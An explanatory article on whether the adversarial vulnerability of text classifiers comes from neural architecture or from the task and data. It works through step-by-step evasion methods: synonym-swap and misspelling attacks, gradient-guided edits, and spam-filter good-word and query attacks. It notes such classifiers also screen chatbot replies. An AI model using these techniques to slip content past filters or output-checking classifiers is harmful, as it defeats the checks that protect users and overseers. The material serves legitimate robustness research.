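# Whether the adversarial vulnerability of text classifiers comes from neural architecture or from the task and data

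## What is an adversarial text, and what could cause one to work?

A text classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign each text to one of a fixed set of classes. Text classifiers filter spam and sort reviews into positive and negative, news stories into topics, and forum posts into toxic and harmless. Companies now also use them to check what chatbots write. In an example from Chandler's *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (2025), a bank wants to run every chatbot reply through a classifier to catch anything resembling financial advice before a customer reads it.

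An adversarial text is a text that someone has edited so that a classifier's label changes although the correct label does not. The edit can be as small as one word. In a real example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a version of BERT labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence and "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100% confidence. BERT is a neural network that Google trained on a large general corpus and that other people adapt to particular tasks.

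Almost all research on such edits has studied neural networks, which makes it hard to tell where the weakness comes from. It might be a property of neural networks, or it might equally come from the reviews and news stories they learn from, in which case a spam filter that only counts words would have it too. Telling these apart requires a careful definition of "adversarial text" and an even more careful definition of "comes from".

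### From text to label

Every text classifier goes through roughly the same stages. It splits the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, characters or bytes. It turns the tokens into numbers and feeds the numbers into a function with learned weights. The function returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

In a linear classifier the function is just a sum. O'Connor (2024), in *Logistic Regression for Text Classification*, sets it out: the program counts how often each word occurs in the document (a "bag of words", since word order drops out) and holds a learned weight β for every pair of class k and word w, so that

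score_k(x) = Σ_w β_{k,w} · count_w(x).

If "superb" has a large weight for the positive class, each "superb" in a review adds that weight to the positive score, regardless of the surrounding words.

A neural network starts instead from embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers, typically a few hundred for each token. Words used in similar ways tend to get similar lists. The next step depends on the architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filters to every run of, say, three to five neighbouring words. A recurrent network, usually an LSTM (long short-term memory), updates a running summary as it reads each token in turn. A transformer such as BERT recomputes each token's list in every layer, using the lists of all the other tokens. A final layer then produces the class scores. Large language models can also classify text from a prompt that describes the classes, with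 no further training. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reports attacks on two such models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, across four classification tasks.

An attacker tries to reduce the classifier's margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The label is correct while the margin is positive, so the attacker searches for an edit that makes it negative. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) sets up the problem this way.

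### What counts as vulnerable

The set N(x) contains the edited versions of a text x that the attack rules permit. A classifier f is vulnerable at x if f(x) is the correct label y, but f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in N(x) whose correct label is still y.

A classifier can withstand nearly every permitted edit and still be vulnerable, because an attacker can search for the one that fools it. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) measured how much this search matters. Its attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. Changing the same proportion of words, but choosing them at random, reduced accuracy only to 68.3%. The weakness is therefore mostly to worst-case edits, and an ordinary test set will show little sign of it.

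N(x) matters just as much. Jin and colleagues permit an edit if Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε, where a separate neural network scores how close the two texts are in meaning and ε is a threshold they set. This test stands in for the real requirement, that people would still give the text the same label. In a sample of their film reviews, human labels for the original and edited versions agreed 92% of the time, so the test is a decent but imperfect substitute. Lowering ε permits more edits and makes every classifier look worse, so we can't say how vulnerable a model is without specifying which edits are allowed.

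### An attack, step by step

Morris and colleagues break any attack into four parts. A goal function tests whether the attacker has won. A transformation proposes edits, constraints throw out the ones that break the rules, and a search method decides what to try next. TextFooler, the attack from Jin and colleagues, shows how the parts fit together. Take an invented review, with invented scores:

"A slow start, but the acting is superb and the final scene is moving."

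The victim model (the classifier under attack) labels it positive, with a score of 0.94. The attacker can only send in texts and get scores back.

1. *Rank the words.* The attacker deletes each word in turn and notes how far the positive score drops. Without "superb" it falls to 0.61, a drop of 0.33. Without "moving" it falls to 0.79. Deleting "acting" barely matters, and deleting "slow" raises the score. Words like "the" and "is" leave the list, because swapping them wrecks the grammar.
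2. *Propose synonyms for the top word.* TextFooler takes up to 50 nearest neighbours of "superb" in a set of embeddings built for finding synonyms, and keeps those above a similarity cut-off. Say this yields "magnificent", "terrific" and "brilliantly".
3. *Apply the constraints.* "Brilliantly" is an adverb, so the part-of-speech check removes it. The sentence-similarity check passes the other two.
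4. *Query the model.* "Magnificent" gives 0.90 and "terrific" gives 0.72. Neither flips the label, so the attacker keeps the more damaging one, "terrific", and moves on.
5. *Repeat with the next word.* For "moving" the candidates are "touching", "stirring" and "shifting". The similarity check rejects "shifting", which belongs to another sense of the word. "Touching" gives 0.66. "Stirring" gives 0.44, the label turns negative, and the search stops.

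The result reads, "A slow start, but the acting is terrific and the final scene is stirring." Two of the fourteen words have changed, and no human reader would call the review negative. If several candidates had flipped the label at once, TextFooler would have kept the one closest in meaning to the original. Jin and colleagues needed 166 queries to attack BERT on a film review of average length (20 words).

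*Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) found that 49% of TextFooler's successful attacks on a BERT classifier of film reviews changed just one word.

Other attacks change one or more of these parts. *TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) adds misspellings to the list of edits. If "foolish" becomes "fo0lish", a model with a fixed dictionary no longer finds the word and substitutes a generic "unknown" token, so the evidence the word provided is lost. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) replaces the one-word-at-a-time search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 60 edited versions, recombines the promising ones and mutates them. In the attack's best case, a model's accuracy drops from 76.8% to 5.8%, though the method changes nearly twice as many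 words as the attacks it is compared with.

All of these can run as black-box attacks, which use only the model's outputs. A white-box attack also uses the weights, and this saves a great deal of guessing. Xu and colleagues estimate the effect of putting word w in place of word v from the gradient, the direction in which the log-probability of the correct label changes fastest as v's embedding moves:

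change in log p(y | x) ≈ ∇ log p(y | x) · (e_w − e_v),

where e_w and e_v are the two embeddings. One pass through the model and back then gives a rough score for every possible replacement at that position, and the attacker need only try out the best ones. It is an approximation, since embeddings of different words lie some way apart and the function may bend in between, so each candidate still has to go through the model.

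### Measuring the damage

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 900 of the 1,000 texts in a test set, so its clean accuracy is 90%. The attacker skips the 100 mislabeled texts, tries the other 900 and flips the classifier's label on 720. The attack success rate is 720 / 900 = 80%. The classifier still labels 180 of the 1,000 texts correctly, so its accuracy under attack is 18%. *SemRoDe* (2024) defines the success rate as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of texts not skipped, and accuracy under attack as the number of failed attacks divided by the total number of texts.

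Accuracy under attack and attack success rate can rank two models differently. Suppose model A has 95% clean accuracy and loses 80% of its correct labels under attack, which leaves it with 19% accuracy. Model B has 75% clean accuracy and loses 75% of its correct labels, which leaves it with 18.75%. Model A is slightly more robust by accuracy under attack, but model B is more robust by success rate. Success rate is the better measure for studying the cause of vulnerability because it excludes mistakes a model makes without an attack. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) restricts the count to correctly classified texts for this reason. The choice of measure matters when comparing old word-counting models with modern networks, because the older models are usually less accurate.

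Papers define success rate differently. *TextDecepter* (2020) defines it as the difference between the two accuracies, which would turn the 80% above into 72%. Success rates from different papers therefore shouldn't be compared without checking the definitions.

An attack's success rate depends on both the model and the attack, so success rates can be used to compare two models only when both have faced the same attack under the same constraints. Morris and colleagues trained one LSTM on 3,000 labelled sentences from film reviews and ran five attacks on it. Its accuracy was 77.3% on clean text, 64.6% under an attack called HotFlip, and 2.2% under another called TextFooler. HotFlip's success rate was therefore 16%, while TextFooler, which has looser rules about which words it may swap, had a success rate of 97%.

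Xu and colleagues propose a measure of robustness that removes some of the dependence on the attacker's skill. For each word w in the vocabulary, κ(w) is the share of correctly labelled texts whose label flips when w replaces one of their words, at whichever position works best. The robustness score ρ is 1 minus the average of κ over the whole vocabulary. ρ does not take meaning into account, so a swap that turns praise into abuse counts the same as a swap of synonyms. κ varies widely between words. According to Chandler's account of the work, some 30 words in a 30,000-word vocabulary (0.1%) could account for almost half the flips in some applications.

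### Five places where the cause could sit

Why did "stirring" flip the invented review? There are at least five sorts of answer.

It could be the architecture, meaning the form of the function apart from its learned weights. Research on images, where this debate began, has produced two architectural explanations that point in opposite directions. As *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) recounts, the earliest one blamed the strong non-linearity of deep networks, which supposedly leaves small pockets of wrong answers around correctly classified inputs. The rival explanation holds that networks are too linear, so that many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the score. (A linear text classifier should then be at least as easy to fool as a network.)

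The cause could be the input representation, meaning tokenization and embeddings. The misspelling trick works on a model with a word dictionary, but there is no obvious reason it should work equally well on a model whose input is single characters. Similarly, the embedding of "stirring" may reflect the word's use in recipes more than in film criticism.

The training data are a third possible cause. For example, "stirring" might have appeared in four training reviews, all of them negative. Such a correlation is a dataset artifact if it links a simple feature to the label because of how the data were collected, not because of the task. Xu and colleagues found that repeatedly inserting the word "online" made a classifier label business stories as technology, which may be the result of an artifact. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019)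 argue more broadly, for images, that the cause is non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in both training and test data but that a permitted edit can reverse. On that view, a model that relies on these features has learned its data correctly.

Another possible cause is the task itself, meaning the rule that connects texts to correct labels and the kinds of text it applies to. The sentiment of a fourteen-word review may depend on two adjectives, so any accurate classifier has to react strongly to single words. A long news story about football contains many words that indicate its topic, so a classifier can rely less on each one. The task is distinct from the data, because two datasets can share a task but differ in their artifacts.

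Last comes the training method. Standard training picks the weights θ that minimise the average error on a fixed sample,

(1/n) · Σ_i loss(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

and no edited text x′ appears anywhere in that sum. Two sets of weights that do equally well on the sample are equally good by this standard, even if one of them falls apart when "moving" becomes "stirring". An early hypothesis about image classifiers, which *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) reviews, put the blame here, on the objective or the training procedure and not on the shape of the network. Adversarial training is the obvious remedy to try: attack the model during training and put the attacked texts, with their correct labels, into the sum.

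These explanations are not exclusive, and researchers have mostly stopped expecting to find a single cause. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) lists architecture, tokenization, embeddings, model size and spurious patterns in the training data as possible factors. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) surveys 77 papers on the role of data and warns that most of them experimented only on images. That is a serious limitation here, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can.

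Other explanations describe what happens inside a network. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that networks pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. This overlap is better thought of as an intermediate step than as a sixth cause, since the other causes shape the packing. Stevinson and colleagues find that correlations in the data determine how the network arranges its features, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that adversarial training reduces the overlap in toy models.

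### What "the architecture causes it" could mean

People who say that neural architecture causes the vulnerability may mean that only neural networks are vulnerable (architecture is necessary), that every neural network is vulnerable whatever its data (architecture is sufficient), or merely that architecture explains why some models are easier to fool than others (architecture affects the degree of vulnerability). People can make the same three claims about the data or the task.

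| Candidate | Necessary | Sufficient | Difference in degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Only neural networks are vulnerable | Every neural network is vulnerable, whatever its data | With the rest equal, some architectures are easier to fool |
| Training data | Without misleading patterns in the data there is no vulnerability | Any model that learns from such data is vulnerable | The same model is easier to fool after training on some datasets |
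| Task | Only certain tasks allow adversarial texts | Every accurate classifier for such a task is vulnerable | Some tasks leave all models easier to fool |

We can test whether the architecture or the data is necessary for the vulnerability by removing each in turn and checking whether the vulnerability disappears. Testing the architecture means training different models on the same data, including at least one that is not a neural network. Tools for this exist, such as TextAttack, by Morris and colleagues, whose documentation includes an example built on two word-count classifiers for film reviews. If even one word-count classifier were fooled by the same edits, that would disprove the claim that only neural networks are vulnerable. To test the data, we would keep the model the same and remove the patterns suspected of causing the vulnerability.

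Testing whether a factor is sufficient means keeping it fixed and varying everything else. A claim that the architecture is enough by itself therefore requires testing the same model with different data, and a claim that the data are enough requires testing the same data with different models. Changing only the training, with model and data both fixed, tests both claims at once. Morris and colleagues did this with the LSTM above, keeping its architecture and the 3,000 sentences the same. After adversarial training against TextFooler, its accuracy under that attack rose from 2.2% to 29.6%, while its clean accuracy fell from 77.3% to 61.9%.

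Taken literally, the claim that a neural architecture is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability is false. Stevinson and colleagues trained small linear networks on an artificial task and found many adversarial examples when the hidden layer was narrower than the number of classes. When it was as wide as the number of classes, they found none in 1,000 attempts. The task involved no language, however, so it remains an open question whether the claim holds for networks that learn from real text. The claim that a neural architecture is necessary also looks doubtful. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, says the phenomenon affects all classifiers, whereas *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) points to experiments in which linear classifiers do not always suffer from it. Both papers draw mainly on images.

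That makes differences in degree the most interesting column of the table, and they are large. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) finds success rates from 30% to 78% among widely used open models. An experiment can attribute such a gap to one cause only if it changes that cause and nothing else. This is hardest to do for the task, because a new task nearly always brings a new dataset. One way to separate the two is to compare several datasets that share a task, such as film-review sentiment, which has at least two standard datasets. Another would be to give the same texts a second set of labels, such as genre instead of sentiment.

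Models also differ in several ways at once. Jin and colleagues trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT on the same reviews, then attacked all three. The convolutional network and the LSTM both take whole words as input and start from the same ready-made embeddings, so a gap between those two is evidence about architecture. BERT takes in pieces of words, has 110 million weights, and had already been pretrained on a large general corpus before it was trained on the labelled reviews. It shares only the task with the convolutional network, and differs in architecture, input representation, data and training.

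## Why are the attacked models almost always neural networks?

Jin and colleagues compared a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT. These three classifiers are the standard targets in this field, and all are neural networks. Researchers seldom have to defend that choice because they usually define the subject as attacks on neural networks.

Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, define an adversarial example as a worst-case change to the input of a deep learning model. They set aside an older survey, which used a spam filter as its example, because it dealt with "machine learning algorithms rather than neural models". They define even a black-box attack as an attack on a deep neural network whose insides the attacker can't see, although such an attacker doesn't need to know what kind of model it is.

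*Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists ten attacks on text classifiers and the models each one targeted. Nine targeted only convolutional or recurrent networks. The other, a misspelling attack called TextBugger (Li and colleagues), also targeted logistic regression. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (Huq and Pervin, 2020) and *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) likewise present adversarial vulnerability as a problem of deep learning.

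The focus on neural networks is odd, because the explanations for adversarial vulnerability in these surveys aren't specific to them. Wang and colleagues give two explanations, excessive linearity and non-robust features, and both should also apply to a linear classifier.

The attacked models have become larger since 2019, but they are still neural networks. Singh and colleagues (2026) and *SEP-Attack* (2026) both attack a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT. *PivotAttack* (2026) adds two lighter relatives of BERT and two large language models, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) attacks models including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attack six language models with a method that needs only the model's predicted label, but they still introduce the problem as one of deep neural networks.

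### Why networks replaced word counts

Part of the explanation is simply that researchers attack the models people use, and for about a decade those have been neural. Consider two invented reviews:

"The plot is not bad, and the acting is good."

"The plot is not good, and the acting is bad."

A bag-of-words classifier gives the same score to any two sentences that contain exactly the same words, even if the word order gives them different meanings. An engineer can add phrases such as "not bad" and "not good" as features by hand, but there are many such phrases and each task needs its own. Neural networks learn their features from the data instead.

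Not every neural network solves the word-order problem. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a plain feed-forward network takes a fixed-size input and keeps no record of order. A convolutional network does better because one of its filters can learn to react to "not bad" wherever it occurs. A pooling step then keeps the strongest reactions, so sentences of any length produce lists of numbers of the same length. Yoon Kim's version, which starts from pretrained word embeddings, became the benchmark for sentence classification. Another version works on single characters, so it needs no word dictionary.

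A filter that spans five words can't connect a "not" to an adjective twelve words later. An LSTM can, at least in principle, because its running summary covers the whole sentence. Three learned gates control how much of each new word enters the summary, how much of the old summary the network forgets, and how much it passes on. But the network has to process the words one at a time, in order, which makes training slow, and information from early words tends to fade along the way.

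Attention removes both limits. In a transformer, the new list of numbers for the token at position i is a weighted average over all positions j,

output_i = Σ_j a_ij · v_j,

where v_j is a list computed from token j, and the weights a_ij, which sum to 1, depend on how well tokens i and j match. "Not" can therefore affect a distant adjective in a single step. The computer can also work on all positions at once during training, so it became practical to train on far more text.

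That mattered most because of pretraining. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, for which nobody has to supply labels. To turn it into a classifier, as *Natural Language Processing Models for Robust Document Categorization* (2026) describes, one attaches an output layer for the task and trains the whole model further on labelled examples. A convolutional network with 5,000 labelled reviews has to learn most of what it knows about English from those reviews and its word embeddings, whereas BERT arrives knowing a good deal already. (More powerful models don't win everywhere. On some hate speech data, logistic regression keeps up with the networks.)

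### Large language models as classifiers

As of 2026, a company that wants a classifier can also just describe the classes to a large language model. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared this approach with fine-tuning BERT and two of its relatives, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. The large language models were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with and without a few examples in the prompt. The scores are macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms within each class and then averages over the classes.

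| Dataset | Best fine-tuned model | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews, 2 classes) | 94.8 (RoBERTa) | 96.5 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| SST-2 (phrases from film reviews, 2 classes) | 94.4 (BERT) | 94.4 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| AG News (news topics, 4 classes) | 94.6 (RoBERTa) | 91.4 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| DBPedia (kinds of entity, 14 classes) | 99.4 (BERT) | 98.8 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

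The language models are more accurate on long film reviews and less accurate on news topics, where the boundaries between classes partly depend on the dataset's own conventions. They also cost much more. Valdes Gonzalez estimates that classifying a million IMDB reviews costs about $33 with RoBERTa and $1,175 with Claude, even without examples in the prompt. Both language models are now old, and newer ones may be more accurate.

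Other comparisons from 2026 also mostly favour fine-tuning. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), the best commercial language model correctly classified 65.9% of 2,000 events from a terrorism database, compared with 72.9% for the weakest of three fine-tuned models. The prompts contained no examples, which probably lowered the language models' scores. In *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026), a fine-tuned Turkish BERT outperformed both prompted language models and classical methods on Turkish sentiment.

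Prompting is most attractive when labels are scarce. According to *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), fine-tuning on few examples is unstable, and fine-tuned models do better once there is enough labelled data. But even with no labels, the best language model in *BTZSC* (2026) scored about five points lower than a reranker, a model built to rate how well two texts match.

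Whether fine-tuned or prompted models perform better hardly matters to the question of what causes the vulnerability. Nearly all of both are transformers, so an attacker who picks the best available model will pick a neural network either way.

### Images, gradients and toolkits

Popularity can't be the whole explanation, since plenty of simple classifiers were in use when this research began. The idea of an adversarial example reached text research from image research, and it brought its victims along. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes to pixels could fool image networks. Goodfellow and colleagues then published a much cheaper way to find such changes, which Zhang and colleagues credit with the most follow-up work in language processing:

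η = ε · sign(∇_x J(x, y)).

Here J is the model's error on image x with correct label y, and every pixel moves by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the error.

A word can't be changed by a small amount ε. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues found a way around this when they attacked an LSTM. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes their attack as picking a word at random, shifting its embedding with the gradient formula, and substituting the real word whose embedding is nearest. The results could be strange. In an example that Wang and colleagues reproduce, replacing "I" with "Excellent" in a review that begins "I wouldn't rent this one" changes its classification from negative to positive. A classifier that only adds up word weights could easily make the same mistake.

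Gradients are convenient for an attacker because deep learning software already computes them automatically for training. Of the seven attacks on Wang and colleagues' list that have a white-box version, their table classes six as gradient-based, and TextBugger's white-box version also ranks words by a derivative. This is a decent reason to attack a network rather than a decision tree, whose output stays flat and then jumps, but it doesn't justify leaving out logistic regression, which has the simplest gradient. In the linear classifier described earlier, the derivative of class k's score with respect to the count of word w is the weight β_{k,w}. Replacing v with w changes the score by β_{k,w} − β_{k,v}, so the gradient gives the exact effect of the swap, whereas for a network it gives an approximation.

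Shared software has since strengthened the habit. When Morris and colleagues described TextAttack in 2020, it came with 82 trained models, and the kinds they name are all neural networks (LSTMs, convolutional networks, BERT and other transformers). They call the software "model-agnostic", meaning that it works with any *deep learning* framework. A researcher testing a new attack or defence can download one of these models and get results comparable with those of other studies. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which presents a method for detecting adversarial texts, takes its BERT classifiers from TextAttack to match the software that generates the attacks.

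*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) illustrates how the choice of models carries over from one paper to the next. Wang and Lin test defences on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa because earlier defence papers used them. They leave out generative language models partly because the existing literature "predominantly focuses on encoder-based models" (models like BERT), and partly because generative models did worse on clean text. At recognising paraphrases, Llama3-8B scored 76.9% without examples in the prompt, against 84.4% for BERT. For attacks they rely on TextAttack, which at the time had none newer than 2020. Each of these decisions is sensible if the aim is to compare defences, but together they mean that the next paper will probably test the same kind of model.

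### A black-box attack needs no network

Most attacks would also run on models that aren't neural networks. Of the 16 that Morris and colleagues include in TextAttack, only HotFlip uses gradients to choose its edits. Otherwise, the classifier just has to accept a list of texts and return an array of scores.

DeepWordBug, the attack by Gao and colleagues, is a good example. It ranks words and then misspells the most important ones, and it cuts accuracy by an average of 68% for an LSTM and 48% for a character-level convolutional network. One of its ranking rules takes its inspiration from the way a recurrent network reads. It scores the word at position i by how much the output changes when that word arrives:

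score(x_i) = F(x_1, …, x_i) − F(x_1, …, x_{i−1}).

F does not have to be a recurrent network in this formula. If F is the raw score of a bag-of-words classifier, the earlier words cancel and the formula returns the weight of word i, which is the correct measure of its importance.

The TextAttack documentation includes an example of an attack on a logistic regression. The example trains two logistic regressions on 8,530 short film reviews, one using plain word counts and the other using counts that give less weight to words found in many reviews. It then runs TextFooler, the synonym attack by Jin and colleagues, on the plain-count model. The software prints a warning that the model's compatibility with the attack's goal is unknown, but runs the attack anyway.

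The attack runs on ten reviews. It skips the five that the model already mislabels and flips the label on the other five. In one, changing "the film provides some great insight" to "the movie provides some admirable insight" moves the label from positive (65%) to negative (60%). In another, changing "good intentions" to "decent intentions" is enough to flip the label.

This probably works because the model keeps only 100 features, chosen from the most frequent words and short phrases in the training reviews. These almost certainly include "good" but not "decent", so replacing "good" with "decent" removes a positive weight from the sum and adds nothing. A misspelling has the same effect on a network with a fixed dictionary.

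The example shows that a synonym attack designed for neural networks can fool a model that has no layers and no embeddings. The 100% success rate is weak evidence, because it comes from only five reviews and a poor classifier, which labels 60% of test reviews correctly when guessing would get 50%. All ten reviews were positive and the model leans towards negative, so the attack only had to remove evidence that a review was positive.

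### What a sample of networks can show

To say that being neural makes a classifier easier to fool is to compare two quantities, with the data and the attack held fixed:

effect = P(fooled | neural) − P(fooled | not neural).

Researchers have measured the success rate of attacks on neural networks many times, but have largely ignored the rate against other classifiers. Suppose attacks on networks succeed 85% of the time on average. If the same attacks also succeed 85% of the time against other classifiers, being neural contributes nothing to the vulnerability, whereas if they succeed only 10% of the time, it contributes a great deal. More attacks on BERT would make the 85% estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show how much being neural contributes.

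The attacked models share more than a neural architecture. *SEP-Attack* and *RTD-Guard* both use AG News, IMDB and Yelp reviews, and *PivotAttack* also uses Yelp. The fine-tuned models also learn in much the same way, by reducing their average error on unedited texts. Anything that all these models share, including the data, could cause their vulnerability. Prompted language models are a partial exception because they aren't fine-tuned on the labelled reviews, but they face many of the same tasks.

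Papers that attack only neural networks can show that some networks are easier to fool than others. They could even refute the claim that every neural network is vulnerable, if one found a network that nobody could fool. But they can't test whether *only* neural networks are vulnerable, a claim that the five film reviews in the TextAttack example already disprove. Testing whether networks are easier to fool than other classifiers requires an accurate non-neural classifier, trained on the same texts as the network and subjected to the same attack.

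## Can text classifiers that are not neural networks be fooled too?

Spammers were fooling non-neural classifiers about a decade before researchers began attacking image networks. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues describe in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) how naive Bayes spam filters worked well at first, until spammers learned to insert innocent words into their messages and break up suspicious words with stray punctuation.

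### Closing the gap

With only two classes, as in a spam filter, the linear classifier described earlier needs just one score for each message x:

s(x) = b + Σ_w β_w · x_w,

where x_w is 1 if the message contains word w and 0 if it doesn't, β_w is the word's weight (positive if the word suggests spam) and b is a constant. The filter blocks the message if s(x) is above a threshold t. To get a blocked message through, the attacker has to close the gap g = s(x) − t.

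Removing a word with weight β_w lowers the score by β_w. Adding a word with a negative weight lowers it by the size of that weight, and replacing v with u lowers it by β_v − β_u. None of these amounts depends on the rest of the message. The attacker can therefore work out the effect of each edit separately, sort the edits and start from the top. If d₁ ≥ d₂ ≥ … are the drops in score, counting only the best edit for each word, then the fewest edits that will do is the smallest k for which

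d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k ≥ g.

No other set of k edits can lower the score further, since these are the k largest drops. (In a neural network the effect of one edit can depend on the others, so a word-by-word search may miss the best combination.)

This makes a linear classifier easy to attack efficiently, but the attack may still need many edits. If the best edit lowers the score by a hundredth of the gap, the attacker needs at least 100 edits. The number needed depends on how large the strongest weights are compared with the gap, which in turn depends on where the weights come from.

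### Weights that come straight from the data

Naive Bayes assumes that words occur independently of one another within each class. Under that assumption the log odds that a message is spam are

log [P(spam | x) / P(legit | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ_w log [P(w | spam) / P(w | legit)],

with the sum running over the words in the message. This has the same form as the linear score above, and the weight of each word is

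β_w = log [P(w | spam) / P(w | legit)].

Training just means counting how often each word occurs in each class. Suppose "meeting" occurs in 40 of every 1,000 legitimate messages and 2 of every 1,000 spam messages. Its weight is log(0.002 / 0.04), or −3.0. If "winner" has the opposite frequencies, its weight is +3.0, so adding one "meeting" to a lottery scam cancels out one "winner", even though the message is still a scam.

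Apart from a small correction for rare words, the −3.0 comes directly from the training messages. "Meeting" is also a non-robust feature, because it predicts that a message is legitimate but a spammer can easily add it.

### Good word attacks

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many such words a spammer needs. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 later messages sent to different users. One was a naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind at the time, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which here is equivalent to logistic regression. Both used the same set of just under 290,000 features, drawn from message text and headers.

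Lowd and Meek set each threshold so that the filter wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that was partly due to labelling error. When they briefly tried 5%, both filters became easier to fool. The algebra predicts this, because with a higher threshold an attacker doesn't have to lower a spam message's score as far to get it through.

A spammer who gets no feedback has to guess which words have negative weights. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spam already contained so many of them. Common English words helped, but Lowd and Meek calculated that the median blocked spam would need between 845 and 2,110 of them. In a better method, which copies the naive Bayes formula, the spammer ranks words by how much more often they occur in ordinary English than in a public archive of spam, and adds the top ones. With the best choice of ordinary English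 text, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy.

A spammer with an account on the mail service can do better by sending test messages. The spammer starts with a legitimate message that the filter delivers and a spam message that it blocks, then changes the first into the second one word at a time until the label flips. This yields two messages, one word apart, on either side of the threshold. The spammer then adds dictionary words, one at a time, to the message that is only just blocked. Any word that gets it delivered must have a negative weight. In a slower version of the attack, the spammer also ranks these good words by strength, pairing each with a spammy word and checking whether the filter delivers the message.

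| Attack | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing, no queries | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083 queries) | 20 (4,262 queries) |
| Best good words found | 29 (61,982 queries) | 9 (68,987 queries) |

The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through. Lowd and Meek also ran the attack on actual messages, adding as many as 100 words picked at random from a list of 1,000 good words. With the stronger list, the naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less spam than before, and the maximum entropy filter blocked 99.9% less. The only remedy they found was to retrain the filters often.

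Sixty thousand test messages are a small share of the output of a spammer who sends ten million. Lowd and Meek proved in *Adversarial Learning* that an attacker who sees only the labels assigned by a linear classifier with yes-or-no features can always evade it with at most twice the smallest possible number of changes, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially.

Their method treats a legitimate message as the spam plus a long list of changes. It undoes any unnecessary change and, where it can, replaces two changes with one. Once neither step is possible, any two of the remaining changes together must lower the score by more than any single unused change would. The best possible attack therefore needs at least half as many changes.

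Alternatively, the attacker can copy the whole classifier. *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that, on news topics, a copy of a logistic regression agreed with the original 95% of the time. The copy was built from the labels the original gave to 10,000 texts. An attacker can read approximate word weights from such a copy. The best copy of a random forest, a model made up of many decision trees, agreed with its original only 73% of the time.

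### The same data, but different exposure

The two Hotmail filters had the same architecture, features and training messages, yet the strongest attack needed 29 words against one filter and 9 against the other. To see why, Lowd and Meek rescaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam scored 1 above the threshold. In the notation above, g = 1, so the spammer needs words whose weights add up to −1.

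The most negative weight was −0.1329 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.6346 in the maximum entropy filter. If every added word had that weight, the median spam would need 8 words to pass naive Bayes (1 / 0.1329 = 7.5) and 2 to pass maximum entropy (1 / 0.6346 = 1.6). Real attacks need more words because all other features have less negative weights.

The *average* negative weights were almost the same, −0.0243 and −0.0229, which works out to 42 and 44 words, so the filters differ mostly in their few strongest words. A spammer who can query the filter searches for those words, but one who is guessing will miss most of them, which may be why maximum entropy held up slightly better against guesses.

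Only the fitting method differs between the two filters. Naive Bayes computes each word's weight separately, from that word's frequencies. Maximum entropy adjusts all the weights together to predict the labels as well as possible. This probably explains the larger weights. If "winner", "lottery" and "prize" tend to occur together, naive Bayes counts each as separate evidence, while maximum entropy allows for the overlap. A typical spam therefore gets a very high score from naive Bayes, and any single good word has little effect by comparison.

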